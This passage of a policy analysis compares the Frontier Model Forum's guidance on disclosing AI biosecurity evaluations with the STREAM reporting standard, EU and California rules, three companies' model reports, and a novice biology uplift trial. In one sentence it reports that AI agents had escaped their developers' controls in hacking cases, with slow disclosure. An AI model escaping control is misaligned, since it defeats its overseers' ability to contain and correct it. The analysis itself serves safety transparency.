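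Two legal worries may discourage companies from sharing more. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust law lets competitors tell each other, and on when the government might have to disclose what companies voluntarily tell it. The antitrust worry is probably smaller for vulnerabilities than for capabilities. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement by US antitrust agencies that somewhat reassures companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. The statement may not settle whether rivals can legally coordinate on AI capabilities or release dates. A company that warns its competitors about an unreleased model's biological capabilities may reveal something about both.

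### What the law adds

Incident-reporting laws often won't cover a worrying test result. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary information sharing from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to the authorities after a defined event. A model that scores 82% on a private benchmark hasn't necessarily caused such an event. The Forum told a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in May 2026 that it has no part in compulsory reporting.

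The EU's Code of Practice covers test results more directly. Developers of the most advanced models can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's text on severe risks. Signatories must assess those risks before putting a model on the market and report their measures to the European AI Office. The level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, so a more worrying result calls for a more detailed report to the regulator, even though the Forum's guidance may lead a developer to tell the public less. A developer can do both because EU confidentiality rules protect what it sends to the Office. Where a public summary is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, the Code lets developers remove material that would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

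According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code also requires developers to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving them. The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules.

The United States has no equivalent national rule for safety incidents. Members of President Trump's AI task force discussed progress towards national reporting standards on 12 November 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. CNA also reports that AI companies often took weeks or months to disclose that AI agents had escaped their controls, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found the cases. Those cases involved hacking, not biology, but they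 are a reason to doubt that voluntary disclosure will be prompt.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. Developers may redact these summaries but, according to Kilpatrick Townsend, must justify the redactions, which should make some omissions easier to question. However, a developer may have nothing to redact if its summary is already vague.

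## How do outside standards and published reports compare with the guidance?

A developer can satisfy a general request for openness with a report that tells readers very little. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *STREAM (ChemBio)* by listing what a model report should include about each chemical and biological benchmark. Most work at Stanford University, the research organization GovAI, or METR and SecureBio, which both test AI models. They revised their drafts after feedback from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

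STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how testers built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model scored, what readers can compare the score with, and what the developer concluded. Each criterion has a minimum and usually some further requirements. On each criterion, a report gets half a point for meeting the minimum, a full point if it also meets all or most of the further requirements, and nothing if it misses any part of the minimum. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough information to check the tests only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

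The score measures only the quality of the reporting. A developer could run a poor test and still get full marks by describing it fully, because readers would then have enough information to see that the test was poor.

### What a developer must do when it withholds something

STREAM lets developers leave sensitive details out of a model report without losing points. But the report must say that the developers gave those details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party must provide an attestation, a published statement about the information it saw.

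The Forum's reporting brief has no equivalent. A government agency may receive restricted information, but nobody has to tell the public that it did, or that the developer withheld anything. The brief also doesn't make outside checks a condition of secrecy, although the Forum lists a separate technical report on them, *Third-Party Assessments*, among its publications.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 3,000 worked answers about why seedlings die. The model's score on a private benchmark rises from 55% to 58%, just below the threshold of 60%. Under the brief, the developer could publish only the 58% score and the fact that it spent 200 hours on elicitation. Readers couldn't tell whether better training data would have lifted the score past 60%. Under STREAM, the developer would either describe the data or show it to an institute, which could then state in the report that the fine-tuning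 was competent.

The value of an attestation depends on its wording. If the signer says only that it received the data, readers learn only that the developer hasn't hidden the data from everyone. It is far more useful for the signer to say that it reviewed the data and thinks the testers tried hard enough, which is what McCaslin and colleagues ask for on elicitation. Readers also need a reason to trust the signer. A company that hopes for more work from the developer would be less convincing than a public institute.

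Omitting information from only some reports can hint that their results are worrying. An attestation wouldn't give that hint if developers obtained one for every report. The main drawback is the time it takes, since developers usually write model reports to tight commercial schedules and waiting for a small institute could delay a release.

McCaslin and colleagues cite the brief when they discuss hazards and when they recommend redacting test questions, and they don't criticize it. But their rule addresses one of the brief's main weaknesses. The Forum could adopt the rule without moving any item to a different tier, because government agencies are already among the permitted recipients.

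### Real conflicts and differences of detail

The table compares what the two documents would have developers publish on four subjects.

| Subject | Public under the Forum's brief | STREAM's minimum | STREAM's further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The research question, if it reveals nothing hazardous about the threat | The type of attacker, the broad form of misuse and the AI ability of concern | Which threat each test relates to, why the test is a suitable measure, and its main limitations |
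| Example question | One question per benchmark, redacted if necessary | One question and a sample answer, redacted if necessary | Whether the question is typical of the test |
| Elicitation | Possibly the hours spent and the general approach | A list of methods, including prompts, tools and any fine-tuning | A detailed account, including the fine-tuning data and the limits on computing time |
| Scores that would rule an ability in or out | No specific request | Whether the test could give strong evidence either way | Which scores would count, why, and when the developer chose them |

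The Forum's guidance and STREAM differ only slightly on example questions. A developer that published a redacted question without an answer would follow the Forum's guidance but still score zero under STREAM, though adding an answer is easy. STREAM's requirement to say whether the question is typical matters more, because it makes it harder for a developer to pick an unusually difficult or harmless one. In STREAM's sample text, the developer places its example in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

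The two documents are also compatible on threat models. The Forum restricts "fully specified" ones, while STREAM requires only a few sentences about the threat model. STREAM's sample text describes a small group of people with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. A developer could publish that much and still keep the full threat model within a trusted network. The two would conflict only if a test result made even the broad form of misuse too sensitive to name.

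The Frontier Model Forum would publish a model's accuracy and risk level but mostly restrict the reasoning that connects them. STREAM conflicts with this by putting that reasoning in the public report. In its sample text, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, while a higher score is weak evidence that it has the ability and calls for more tests. The developer in the example registered this interpretation with an outside party before running the test, so it couldn't raise the threshold to 65% after seeing a score of 62%.

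STREAM's argument is more convincing. A threshold describes the developer's standards, not the model's abilities, so an attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that 60% would have caused concern. The Forum evidently considers thresholds suitable for public discussion, since its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) offers guidance on how developers can determine whether a model has reached one.

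The Forum's guidance and STREAM differ most on elicitation. The Forum would let developers publish the hours spent and the general approach, which is less than STREAM's minimum. For full credit, STREAM also requires a description of the fine-tuning data, whereas the Forum wants developers to keep private the specifics of any data that improved a model's score on a biology benchmark. A developer might satisfy both by giving only the dataset's size and general subject. If that is too sensitive, STREAM lets the developer withhold it and obtain an attestation.

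McCaslin and colleagues also say their standard shouldn't force developers to reveal proprietary methods. The two documents therefore disagree more about whether someone independent must see secret material than about what may stay secret.

STREAM also covers some facts that the Forum's list leaves out and that would not help an attacker. Under STREAM, a report should state how long the safety team had to consider the results before the model's release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed about what the results meant. Readers would reasonably trust a conclusion more if the team had two weeks to reach it rather than two days.

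### How three model reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies STREAM to the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of STREAM's authors did the grading. Two of them graded most of the benchmarks separately, then all three settled disagreements together and sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

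They recorded the best result that any report achieved on each criterion. At least one report fully satisfied eight criteria and at least one partly satisfied another eight, while no report met the remaining seven. (The total is 23 and not 28, apparently because the study counts alternatives such as human and automated grading as one.)

Individual reports did much worse. OpenAI's met at least the minimum on 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for a single benchmark was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. These counts include criteria that earned only half credit, and the study gives no total score for any report.

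The companies often omitted different things. All three used versions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting. Google DeepMind reported margins of error but not human experts' scores, while the other two reported experts' scores but not margins of error. Across its benchmarks, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was capable enough to be a concern. When the researchers added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six.

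The Forum's guidance might not have prevented that omission, because it calls for a human baseline only in tests that involve human participants. STREAM requires a human comparison for every benchmark or an explanation of why there isn't one.

The troubleshooting test also shows why a report should state the format of its questions. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested the two models on its recommended version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only the first pair of scores would have concluded that the newer model was no better, and that comparison is what matters most in a safety test. OpenAI did name the format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI was hardly hiding anything.

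No report included an example question from any benchmark, a full account of elicitation, or a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing one, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't say how the results would combine to indicate a higher level of risk.

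The missing example questions are harder to excuse than the missing elicitation details, which the companies could leave out and still follow the Forum's guidance. All three companies belong to the Forum, and between four and 14 weeks before their reports appeared, it had asked for one redacted question per benchmark, regardless of the test's result. The companies may have worried that a published question would enter training data, but a single question adds little risk. OpenAI had only four weeks to act on the brief, but these reports suggest that the brief had little immediate effect on what the Forum's own members published.

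These findings describe reporting in spring 2025. The researchers warn that three reports from a short period may not be typical, and they had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. The counts shouldn't be used to judge the same companies' reports in autumn 2026.

### A laboratory trial that published its methods

The Forum is most cautious about uplift studies, which STREAM's 28 criteria don't cover. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of how much researchers can publish about such a study.

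The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that had the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI models. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

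The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2%), against five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), so this measure showed no sign that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis designed after the trial estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

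Active Site, which ran the trial, concluded in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gave "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair, but the confidence should be modest. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%.

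Readers can make this criticism because Hong and colleagues published the figures behind it. They also published their analysis plan and code, the criteria for success, the time allowed and the training participants received. They disclosed that they had lowered the standard for one task after the trial ended but before they knew who was in which group. They also disclosed that four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI. This covers most of what McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting in their preliminary advice on uplift studies, such as the sample, the statistical power, the models and whether participants followed the rules.

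The data availability statement lists the registration document and the analysis plan, but not the participants' conversations with the models. Those conversations would help other researchers work out why AI helped so little, though they might also show which requests produced useful answers.

The researchers still published much more about the trial than the Forum's default for uplift studies allows, probably because they used harmless materials and tasks that didn't add up to a dangerous project. The reassuring result doesn't formally explain the difference, because the Forum doesn't list in-depth methods among the items whose tier depends on the result. The paper supports judging each part of a study by its own hazard, since the researchers could publish even a detailed account of the design once the tasks were safe.

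Publishing the trial was also valuable because benchmarks alone gave a more alarming picture. One of the people who ran it wrote for METR (2026) that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But in the trial, novices with access to o3 and other leading models completed the core tasks no more often than those without AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer models and more practised users might do better.

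The Forum helped pay for the trial, and staff from all six of its member firms helped with the design or operations. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The Forum also had one representative on the board that assessed the risks of publishing the paper and authorized its release. The paper thanks ten board members, including Meserole, the Forum's executive director. In its announcement of what appears to be the same study, the Forum promised that an "independent advisory board" would review the results first. One seat in ten doesn't give a funder control, but "independent" overstates the board's separation from the funders, since two of them had seats on it.

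The paper doesn't say whether the board asked the researchers to remove anything, or what the board would have done if 40% of the AI group had finished the core tasks. If boards let researchers publish reassuring results but hold back alarming ones, the published evidence will make AI look less dangerous than it is. Registering a trial publicly before it begins partly addresses this, because outsiders then know that the trial took place and can ask what happened to the results.
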